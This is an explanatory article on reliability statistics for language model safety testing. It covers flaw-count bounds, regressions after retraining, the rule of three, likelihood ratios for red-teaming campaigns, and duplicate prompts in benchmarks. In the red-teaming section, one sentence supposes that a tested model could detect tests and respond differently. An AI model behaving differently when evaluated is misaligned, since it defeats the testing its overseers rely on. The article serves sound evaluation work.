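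Two later studies found the opposite of Fenton and Ohlsson's result. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) examined three telecommunications projects and found that modules with no later flaws contained only 13% to 36% of the early flaws. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) examined five releases of a product from the same company as the system Fenton and Ohlsson studied, and found that such modules contained only 2% to 26%.

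As before, those percentages depend on how many modules had no later flaws. In one of the five releases, such modules made up half of the code but contained only 26% of the early flaws. Across the five releases, the correlation between early and later counts ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Early counts were therefore informative, but to very different degrees even within one product.

Differences in how much effort went into finding flaws could explain the disagreement. Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe a project, studied by Wu and others, in which the 38% of modules that had looked good in testing contained 94% of the flaws found in the field. The pattern did not recur in the next project, although the same developers used the same tools. Wu and the others attributed the difference to how much reviewing and testing each project received.

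The three module studies also counted later flaws at different stages. Fenton and Ohlsson counted flaws from the first year of operation, and Andersson and Runeson counted those from the first months. Galinac Grbac and colleagues had no data from operation and counted only flaws found in tests at the customer's site. All three studies counted each flaw once, however many failures it caused, so their correlations relate early flaw counts to later ones, not to failure rates.

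### The same flaws with different inputs

Even a complete list of flaws would not give the failure rate without the input distribution. Derek Jones (2026) tested this directly in *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced*, using programs from Ron, Baudry and Monperrus. They had used AI coding agents to write many versions of a program that decides whether a set of radar points indicates an incoming missile, and had tested the versions on points spread evenly over a square. Jones reran the tests on the same programs with points drawn more often from particular parts of the square.

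For three of the programs, the failure rate rose to as much as 3.9 times its original level. Choosing a different random sample from the original distribution changed the number of failures by only 10–20%. A fourth program, written in Python, did not follow the same pattern, which Jones attributes to its different mistakes. The inputs were artificial, so the test doesn't show how much real users differ, but each program had the same number of flaws throughout.

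A few flaws also caused most of the failures in a study outside IBM. Nagel and Skrivan had human programmers write versions of the same missile program and tracked down each mistake. *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (Jones, 2026) reports that one mistake caused about 80% of the wrong outputs and a second caused 16%. Fixing those two would have prevented nearly all the observed failures, however many other mistakes remained.

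The number of people using a program also affects how many of its flaws are reported. In an analysis of 14,565 programs in the Debian operating system, Jones found that the number of reported flaws grew roughly as the number of installations to the power 0.3. By that formula, a program with a thousand times as many installations has about eight times as many reported flaws. Individual programs varied hugely around this trend, but a long public list of flaws may partly reflect a program's popularity.

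### Can we expect the same of language models?

Testers who sample from real use should also find a language model's common flaws first. This requires only that some flaws are triggered more often than others. We have no similar reason to expect Adams's percentages to apply to language models. They describe IBM products of the 1970s, and there may be no natural way to sort a language model's flaws into the rows of Adams's table, because the flaws are not separate pieces of code.

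The steady improvement in the debugging examples is even less certain to carry over to language models. It depends on each repair leaving the other flaws unchanged, and retraining a language model can change its behaviour on many other inputs. Suppose retraining removes a flaw that causes 5% of a model's failures but makes every other failure 10% more common. The model then has one fewer flaw but a 4.5% higher failure rate (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045), and developers who tested only the repaired behaviour would miss the increase.

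## When does a flaw count put a limit on the failure probability?

If developers fix every flaw they find, a flaw count puts an upper limit on the failure probability after a long enough period of use, because any flaws still hidden by then probably trigger rarely. In 1996, Bishop and Bloomfield published a formula that calculates this limit from the number of flaws and the amount of use, without using the trigger rates.

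### Deriving the limit

Take a flaw with a trigger rate of λ per query. The probability that it stays hidden for *t* queries is about e^(−λ*t*). If it does cause a failure, developers fix it and it causes no more. Its expected contribution to the failure probability after *t* queries is therefore its trigger rate times the chance that it is still there:

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$$

After 100,000 queries, this gives:

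| Trigger rate | Chance that the flaw is still there | Expected failures per 100,000 further queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.09 |

Common flaws contribute little because testers almost certainly find them, and very rare flaws contribute little because they hardly ever cause a failure. The worst rate lies in between. The slope of the curve is (1 − λ*t*)e^(−λ*t*), which is zero when λ = 1/*t*. A flaw with that rate contributes 1/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718. No flaw can contribute more, so *N* flaws contribute at most

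$$\frac{N}{et}$$

Bishop and Bloomfield derived this limit for continuous running time. Bishop (2002) proved in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* that the same limit holds for separate tests, and so for queries. The limit still holds when flaws overlap, because overlap can only lower the failure probability.

Suppose a language model has 5 flaws left. Testers send it 100,000 realistic queries, and developers fix each flaw the first time it causes a failure. The expected failure probability is then at most 5/(2.718 × 100,000), or about 1.8 in 100,000. After ten million queries, it would be at most about 1.8 in ten million. Developers can also use the formula before testing starts to work out how many queries they need. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 1.8 million queries.

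### Getting the count right

If the model had 50 flaws, the limit should have been 18 in 100,000, so a count that is ten times too low makes the limit ten times too low. Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, observe that the formula replaces estimating reliability with estimating *N*, and warn that a conservative formula doesn't guarantee a conservative result. Chao's estimate of unseen flaws is a particularly risky input because it is a lower bound, and the formula needs a number that is not too low.

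*N* is the number of flaws at the start of the test, including the ones that testers find. Suppose each of the 5 flaws had a trigger rate of one in 100,000, and testers found 3 of them. The remaining 2 would cause 2 failures per 100,000 queries, but putting *N* = 2 into the formula gives only 0.7 per 100,000. The formula allows for the chance that the test finds each flaw, and these 2 have already escaped the test.

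The limit also holds only on average, so a particular model can exceed it. With 5 flaws at the worst rate, there is a 26% chance that at least 3 survive the test, giving a failure rate of at least 3 per 100,000 queries. For a single flaw, the limit on the average is 0.37/*t*, while a limit that holds with 95% confidence is about 3/*t*, eight times as high.

### How pessimistic is the formula?

The failure probability reaches the limit only if every flaw has a trigger rate of about 1/*t*. Model B, for example, has 3,000 flaws that each trigger once in a billion queries. After a million queries, the limit is about 1,100 failures per million, but the model fails only 3 times per million. After a billion queries, the limit is 1.1 failures per million, which is exactly the model's failure rate at that point.

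Real flaws usually have a wide range of trigger rates, so only some of them are near the worst rate at any given time. Bishop and Bloomfield considered flaws whose trigger rates are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, with as many between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. If the rates span five orders of magnitude, the limit is too high by a factor of about 4. For the model with 5 flaws, the expected failure probability would be about 0.4 in 100,000 instead of 1.8 in 100,000.

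The result is similar for the IBM flaws that Adams studied. For a program with 1,000 flaws in Adams's proportions, the formula gives a limit of 3.7 failures a year after 100 years of running time, and the expected rate is 1.0. After 1,000 years, the limit is 0.37 and the expected rate is 0.20. After only 10 years, however, the limit is 37 failures a year, which is more than the 8.4 that the program had before any fixes, so a flaw count is of little use early in testing.

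Knowing more about the trigger rates can lower the limit. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, assume that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, which fits data from IBM and from the Stratus operating system. For complex programs, this lowers the limit by a factor of two or three. They explain the distribution by the way programs branch. An input has to pass many decision points to reach a particular piece of code, so its chance of getting there is a product of many varying probabilities, and such products tend to follow this distribution. Inputs don't reach a language model's flaws through branches in its code, so developers would need separate evidence before using the lower limit.

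### What happens when the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the input distribution stays the same, that developers fix a flaw as soon as it causes a failure, and that a fix changes nothing else. Bishop and Bloomfield relaxed each assumption in turn.

**Changing inputs.** When people start using a system in a new language, the failure rate can jump, because months of use in other languages will not have exposed flaws that appear only in this one. Bishop and Bloomfield predict a saw-tooth pattern, with a jump for each new kind of use and a decline as developers fix the flaws it reveals. In the long run, the original limit applies again. If four languages each have a quarter of the flaws and get a quarter of the use, the quarters cancel and the limit is still *N*/(e*t*).

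A change in inputs can raise the limit sharply. Bishop calculated the rise for a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. If testers used mostly mid-range sensor readings, the limit would rise 115-fold when the program then received readings spread evenly over the range, and 346-fold when it received mostly extreme readings, because the tests would seldom have run the code that handles extremes. If they tested with evenly spread readings instead, switching to either of the other distributions would raise the limit by a factor of 1.2 at most. Bishop's method compares how often each piece of code runs before and after the change, so it has no obvious equivalent for a language model, which runs largely the same code whatever the query.

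If a flaw has to cause *d* failures before developers find and fix it, the limit becomes *Nd*/(e*t*). If each fix takes ten failures, the limit for the model with 5 flaws rises from 1.8 to 18 in 100,000.

**Bad fixes.** A repair may replace one flaw with another that triggers far more often. If developers introduce a flaw after 90,000 of the 100,000 queries, only the last 10,000 could have revealed it, and it alone could contribute 3.7 failures per 100,000 queries, twice the limit for all 5 original flaws. After several million more queries, its late introduction would hardly matter. Bishop and Bloomfield conclude that bad fixes have little effect in the long term, but their argument assumes each repair replaces one flaw with one other. If repairs keep adding several flaws each, *N* grows and so does the limit.

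### Checks against real programs

Bishop and Bloomfield tested the formula on data from PODS, an experiment in which three programs did the same job and testers compared their outputs. The programs contained 31 distinct flaws, so the formula predicts an average time to the next failure of at least e*t*/31. Most observed times were longer. One was far shorter because a repair had introduced a new flaw, but reliability soon recovered.

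The PODS check used the true number of flaws, which developers would not normally know. For programs in commercial use, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed 50% more flaws than people had found. In two data sets published by the software engineer John Musa, the average time between failures sometimes fell below the predicted minimum, probably because usage kept changing. For a telephone exchange, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum, but it dropped after extensive use, apparently when new sites started using the equipment. Because the flaw counts were guesses based on flaws already found, these comparisons support the general pattern more than the exact limit.

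Bishop later measured the trigger rates of 12 known flaws in the reactor program and calculated how the failure probability would fall if developers fixed every flaw perfectly. It stayed below 12/(e*t) for all three input distributions, but this is weak evidence for the limit because the derivation guarantees it for any set of rates. The calculations for changed inputs were a more serious test, since the predicted jumps rest on further assumptions. In those calculations, the failure probability rose sharply but stayed within the rescaled limit.

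### Too many tiny flaws

Suppose a model has a million flaws, each triggered by one query in a billion. Together they cause a failure in one query in 1,000. A test of 100,000 queries would reveal about 100 of the flaws, and fixing those would lower the failure probability by only 0.01%. The formula gives a limit of 3.7, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

Bishop and Bloomfield point out that with an unlimited number of ever smaller flaws, testing and repair would leave the failure rate unchanged. In *The Missing Mass Problem*, Berend and Kontorovich (2011) prove a more general result: when the number of possible categories is infinite, the expected unseen mass still falls towards zero, but for any given rate of decline, there is a distribution for which it falls more slowly. A flaw count therefore sets a useful limit only if it is finite and much smaller than the number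 of queries.

A language model could have 5 flaws or a million, depending partly on how people divide them. The formula partly determines how to divide them, because it requires each repair to remove one flaw. If a tester logs "wrong doses for children" as a single flaw but each patch corrects only one drug, the tester has to count one flaw per drug instead. If each patch corrects only one wording of one question, the count could be enormous.

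### When the count might be zero

A system with no flaws never fails, however long people use it. Nobody can be certain that a system is flawless, but someone might be 90% confident. Let θ be the probability that it has no flaws, which engineers call the *probability of perfection*, and let *q* be its failure probability if it does have some. The chance of getting through *n* independent uses without a failure is

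$$\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^n \ge \theta$$

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first stays the same. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that has to work 10,000 times. An assessor could be 90% sure that it will work all 10,000 times by showing that its probability of failing each time is at most one in 100,000. A 90% probability of perfection would give the same assurance, even if the system had to work ten billion times.

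An estimated count below one can provide a lower limit on the probability that a program has no flaws. If similar programs contain 0.1 flaws each on average, at least 90% of them must contain none. Bishop and Bloomfield use this to extend their theory in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002), although they admit that such a low estimate is hard to justify. It may be easier to justify if the count includes only dangerous flaws.

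A claim of perfection also depends less on the input distribution, because if no permitted input causes a failure, it doesn't matter how often each one occurs. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, still ties the definition to a specific operating environment, since a program can be flawless in one environment and fail on inputs that occur only in another.

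Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that the certification of aircraft software already relies on this idea without stating it. The standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software at level D, three levels down. Assessors don't expect the extra work to find any flaws, so its purpose must be to increase confidence that there are none. Test flights then only have to justify confidence in the first few months of service with a small fleet, and each period without failures helps justify confidence in the next. Rushby and colleagues propose this as an explanation and suggest asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

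Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, suggest that a high θ is believable for a few lines of thoroughly checked code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold. They also suggest it for a larger program with a formal proof that rules out one particular kind of failure, but reject it for word processors and large telephone exchanges.

Even for simple programs, there is little evidence that can show a program has no flaws. A mathematical proof shows that code meets a written specification, but the specification may be wrong. A statistical argument would require many similar programs known to be flawless, and a program that has run for years without failing may still contain a rare flaw. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore claim only that the failure probability is probably either zero or extremely small. This guarantee slowly weakens with use. Suppose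 we are 90% confident that a system's chance of failing on each query is at most one in a billion, and it answers a million queries a day. After 1,000 days, the guaranteed chance of no failure has fallen from 90% to about 33%.

A high θ also doesn't limit how often the system would fail if it does have a flaw. The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, had a guidance defect that was certain to destroy the mission. Few people would accept a system for flying passengers if we were 90% sure it was flawless but it would fail in 1% of uses if we were wrong. Bertolino and Strigini therefore recommend realistic testing as well, even when it can't run for long enough to prove the reliability required. Strigini and Povyakalo combine the two kinds of evidence. They calculate that if θ is 50% and a system has run for a year without failing, the chance of a second failure-free year with the same amount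 of use is above 80%, whatever the value of *q*.

One failure reduces θ to zero. After a repair, the developers have a new product and need a new argument that it is flawless. Restarting the original test after the repair can be too lenient, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) show in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. Suppose a regulator wants 99% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. If the regulator starts with no view about the system's quality, the test needs 4,602 uses without a failure. If the system fails on the 1,000th use and the developers fix it, the test should then require another 5,635 uses without a failure, because such an early failure suggests poor work. This figure still doesn't account for the possibility that the fix added a new flaw.

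A general-purpose language model cannot realistically be expected to be flawless. Ordinary sampling gives every possible next word some probability, unless developers cut off the least likely ones, so almost any bad output has a chance above zero. Perfection is more plausible for simple software around the model, such as a few lines of code that reject any payment above a fixed amount.

### Which assumptions does a retrained model break?

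The assumption that a fix changes nothing else fails most clearly when a model is retrained. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an older version of a model got right and its successor got wrong. One version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the next version named the howler monkey.

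Sheng and Lu counted such reversals for five updates within the same model family, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The older models had solved 43 to 125 of the problems, and each successor failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. Every update therefore broke at least 8% of the working answers. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each update was a whole new version. A brief round of training aimed at one flaw might break far fewer answers, but the study gives no reason to assume that it would break none.

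If retraining can raise the trigger rate of any flaw, queries from before the retraining are no longer evidence that the remaining flaws are rare. To be cautious, developers should count only the queries made since the retraining and estimate *N* again. Suppose they retrained the model after 90,000 of the 100,000 queries, and it again had 5 flaws. Only the last 10,000 queries would count, so the limit would be 18 in 100,000 instead of 1.8. Developers who retrain after every discovery would never run many queries on any one model.

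The other assumptions are also doubtful. Developers often collect many failures before they retrain, and a patch may only make a flaw rarer. Users change what they ask as a model gains new features, which produces the saw-tooth pattern even if the model itself stays the same.

Developers can avoid the problems with repairs by leaving the model unchanged during the test. The expected unseen mass is then still at most *N*/(e*t*), as Berend and Kontorovich prove independently, because the chance that a flaw stays hidden does not depend on repairs. Suppose the model has 5 flaws, and in 100,000 queries one of them causes three failures and another causes one. The known flaws then account for about 4 failures per 100,000 queries, and the unseen ones for at most about 1.8 on average. If the developers retrain the model to remove the two known flaws, they will need a new test to check whether those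 flaws are gone and what else has changed.

A filter that blocks the model's answers on one narrow topic is closer to the kind of repair Bishop and Bloomfield had in mind. The model's answers on other topics stay the same, so the earlier queries still count. Developers would still have to check how often the filter blocks good answers by mistake.

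## How low a failure probability can testing without failures establish?

If a model answers *n* independent test queries without a failure, its failure probability is probably below 3/*n*. This limit doesn't depend on the number of flaws, so testers don't have to decide where one flaw ends and the next begins. It is also more informative than the Good–Turing estimate, which is zero for any test without failures, however short.

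### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of queries. Its chance of answering *n* independent queries without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

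AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. If it handles 100,000 prompts without a failure, the limit is 3 in 100,000. A model within that limit could still fail 30 times a day if it answers a million queries a day.

A model is likely to pass the test only if its failure rate is well below the limit that passing would establish. Model A, which fails on 3 queries in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing a test of 10,000 queries. Model B, which fails on 3 in a million, has a 97% chance, but passing shows only that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

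The limit is also weaker if the checker misses failures. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) corrects for this by replacing *p* with *p* times the share of failures that the checker catches. If it catches half of them, the limit after 100,000 queries with no detected failures is 6 in 100,000 instead of 3 in 100,000.

A test with one failure is still useful, provided that developers leave the model unchanged, but it takes more runs to reach the same confidence. Littlewood and Wright's regulator needed 4,602 runs without a failure to be 99% confident of fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses. With one failure, the regulator would need 6,635 runs in total, and with nine, 18,778.

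"95% confidence" means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a particular model that passed has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Suppose developers test 1,000 bad models that fail at exactly the limiting rate and 10 good ones that never fail. About 50 of the bad models pass by luck, along with all 10 good ones, so about five out of six models that pass are bad. Estimating how likely a model that passed is to be good therefore requires an estimate of how likely it was to be good before the test.

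### The chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper does this with Bayesian statistics, which start from an assessor's beliefs and update them on the evidence. Suppose the assessor knows nothing beforehand and treats all failure rates λ as equally plausible. After *t₀* hours without a failure, high rates are less plausible than low ones, in proportion to e^(−λ*t₀*). A system with rate λ has an e^(−λ*t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. Averaging this over the updated beliefs gives

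$$\int_0^\infty t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When *t* equals *t₀*, the formula gives one half, so a system that has run for *t₀* hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another *t₀* hours. The same formula applies if we count queries instead of hours. After 100,000 queries without a failure, the chance of no failure is 91% for the next 10,000, 50% for the next 100,000 and 9% for the next million.

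A limit on the failure probability can sound more reassuring than these predictions. After 4,602 failure-free runs, the same regulator should give the system only an 82% chance of completing the next 1,000 uses without failing. Strigini and Littlewood therefore recommend stating requirements as predictions, especially for critical systems.

### Why very low rates require strong beliefs beforehand

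Equipment in airliners is commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An assessor with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion failure-free hours just to expect an even chance of another billion.

Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed, but it then has to supply most of the confidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a system should have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but testers can run it for only 1,000. After a test with no failures, an assessor with no prior knowledge would give it a 0.1% chance. Two assessors who do reach 50% had already put the chance at 45.8% and 49.9% before the test, so the test added at most 4.2 percentage points.

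Both assessors expected the system to pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it will last a million hours, given that it passed, is the earlier chance that it would last that long divided by the earlier chance that it would pass. The first assessor had given it about a 92% chance of passing and a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the chance after passing is 50%. An assessor who had given it only a 20% chance of passing could start with a 10% chance of its lasting a million hours and also end at 50%. A short test is therefore informative if the main worry is that the system is very bad, but much less informative if the worry is a flaw that causes a failure every 100,000 hours.

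A good track record provides some prior confidence, but not much. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has produced *n* products, all reliable enough, and nothing else is known about the method, the next product has an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of being reliable enough too. After eight successes, that is 90%. Even this figure is valid only if the new product is similar to the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are.

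### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion without using prior beliefs. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before failing, which would take 1.14 million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is this low would take three times as much running, all of it without a failure.

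Language models are easier to test in this respect, because developers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for real users to send queries. In an example from Butler and Finelli, a system receives one input a month but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, so the testing time falls to 16 days. They add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, as it does for many answers from language models. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot answering a million queries a day fails less than once in ten years, testers would have to check about 11 billion answers.

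Engineers have tried to avoid such long tests by combining several programs that do the same job. If three programs fail independently, each on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two of them do, the system fails on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

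Testers can easily miss this kind of dependence when joint failures are rare. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the programs fail independently, a pair should fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if a pair actually fails together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. Developers face the same difficulty when they put a filter behind a language model. If the model gives a dangerous answer to one query in 1,000 and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one missed dangerous answer per million queries. The true rate could be much higher if queries in an obscure language tend to defeat both the model and the filter.

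Cheaper computing has since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed their argument after 20 years and found its basic message still valid. They agreed that testers could now simulate far more use, but expected other doubts to limit what testing could establish, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checker recognises failures. They also objected to readers crediting them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

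Small errors in the input distribution matter more as the target failure probability gets lower. Suppose one real query in 100,000 is of a kind that testers never send, and the model fails on every such query. This would hardly affect a claim that the model fails on fewer than one query in 1,000, but a claim of fewer than one in a million would be wrong by a factor of ten, even after a trillion tests without a failure.

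A modest number of tests can still rule out serious problems. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of the synchronisation bug that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. The bug had more than a one in 100 chance of causing a failure on each mission, so about 300 realistic simulated launches would have had at least a 95% chance of revealing it.

### How much should a clean result change our minds?

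Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by comparing two possible failure rates. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate. For rates *p* and *rp*, where *r* is less than 1, it is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

Suppose a model fails on either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and we think the two rates equally likely before testing. The model would pass a test of 520 prompts without failures 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.77. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 would be strong evidence for the lower rate. With a ratio of 0.77, passing the test reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%.

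To reduce the odds of the higher rate to a fraction τ of what they were, the test needs about

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p(1-r)}$$

clean prompts. Kaur derives τ from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as delaying a safe one, and the odds were even to begin with, the test has to cut the odds by a factor of 100. The table gives Kaur's figures for telling each rate from half that rate.

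| Higher rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts at that rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

Existing benchmarks are therefore large enough to test for common failures but far too small for rare ones, since the largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

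Kaur also uses the formula to find the lowest failure rate that a test of a given size can address. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. A model with that rate would pass 25% of the time and a model with half that failure rate would pass 50% of the time, so a clean result only halves the odds of the higher rate against the lower one. For lower rates, a clean result changes the odds less, and Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

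This boundary depends on using 100,000 prompts, requiring the odds to halve and comparing the model with one that fails half as often. If we require a tenfold cut in the odds, the boundary rises to 4.6 in 100,000. If we compare the model with one that never fails, it falls to 0.7 in 100,000. With ten million prompts, the original boundary would be 100 times lower, so a laboratory with a cheap and accurate automatic checker could go well below Kaur's figure.

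When failures are rare, finding one is much stronger evidence about their rate than finding none. If the rate is either one in 10,000 or one in 20,000, a clean result on 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%, while a single failure nearly doubles them. Kaur finds that when the higher rate is twice the lower, the clean result is the stronger evidence once the higher rate is above about one in 750. But if the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, a single failure in 520 prompts is also evidence for the lower rate, because we would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one.

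### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A test can be much shorter if acceptable and unsafe models respond to it very differently. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would get a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign gets no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence if unsafe models fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable models on one in 2,000.

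The strength of evidence from a failed campaign also depends on how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds. Five failed campaigns of this kind are weaker evidence than one of the first kind.

Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the argument. To measure real ones, developers would need a model known to be unsafe, and would have to run the whole campaign against it several times. If the campaign succeeds ten times out of ten, the reasoning behind the rule of three lets us be 95% confident only that its success rate is at least 74%. If it also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models, a failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of at least 3.5, not 9. The success rate against acceptable models is even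 harder to measure, because somebody has to know that those models are acceptable. The calculation also assumes that the model being tested would respond like the known unsafe one, which might not be true if the tested model can detect tests.

When an expert sends 100 prompts, choosing each one in light of the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial, not 100. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert or a fresh random seed. A campaign that finds no failures is evidence that the model resembles acceptable models, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how often the model fails for ordinary users.

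### A hundred copies of one prompt

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes one harmful request and rewords it slightly 99 times. If the model always treats the 100 versions alike, they amount to one trial. Without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is then 95%, rather than the 3% that 100 independent trials would give.

Real benchmarks contain many near-copies. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are nearly identical to others in the set, using a strict threshold for similarity. Removing 45% of the 520 prompts would leave 286, and the upper limit on the failure probability after a test with no failures would rise from 0.57% to about 1%.

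The number of trials that a set of near-copies is worth depends on how similarly the model treats them. Statisticians estimate it by dividing the number of prompts by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, Kaur calculates a divisor of 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153. This is an approximation, and it has a particular problem when a test produces no failures. If every outcome is the same, the test contains no information about ρ, so testers have to take it from other tests or assume a value.

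Repetition is harmless if it comes from random sampling of real use. If half of all users ask the same question, about half of a random sample will be copies of it, and each copy is still a fair draw from the input distribution. Repetition is a problem when testers write the copies themselves, because the test then covers fewer kinds of input than one would expect from its size.

Sampling several answers to each prompt can cause similar confusion. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful answer. The 1,640 answers are not 1,640 independent trials, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Readers also can't work out what share of the answers were harmful, because the card gives only the number of prompts.

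Correlation can also arise because one failure makes the next more likely. A program may corrupt its own memory, or a chatbot may repeat an early mistake throughout a conversation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with a fixed probability that each failure is immediately followed by another. Suppose a system fails on one input in 10,000 overall, and 90% of failures are followed by another. Failures then come in runs of ten on average, and a new run begins about once in 100,000 inputs. The system has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests, compared with about one in 22,000 if its failures were independent.

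In the most extreme case, every test has the same outcome as the first, so a system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are. Salako and Zhao show that an assessor who takes this possibility seriously could even *lose* confidence as the system passes more tests. If the tests are independent, even a very good system should fail eventually. After a long enough run without a failure, it is more plausible that the tests are too easy or the checker is broken.

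This is a worst-case result, because Salako and Zhao assign the assessor's doubts in whatever way reduces confidence most. Their early calculations suggest that the effect is much smaller if the assessor thinks the system might have no flaws at all, since a flawless system would also pass every test. Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that a test with some failures can occasionally justify more confidence than a test with none. A likely reason is that a few isolated failures show that the tests can reveal failures and that one failure doesn't usually lead to another. Testers can check directly whether the tests can reveal failures by planting known bad answers among the results and counting how many the checker catches.

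## How is the chance of a rare harmful output measured for a single prompt?

Testers can measure a prompt's elicitation probability by sending the model the same prompt many times and counting the bad answers. If bad answers are very rare, testers can use fewer samples by drawing answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

Many prompts get a safe response on some tries and an unsafe one on others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different kinds of response on different tries, such as a refusal on one and partial help on another. Responses were least consistent for requests for copyrighted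 text and most consistent for requests about self-harm.

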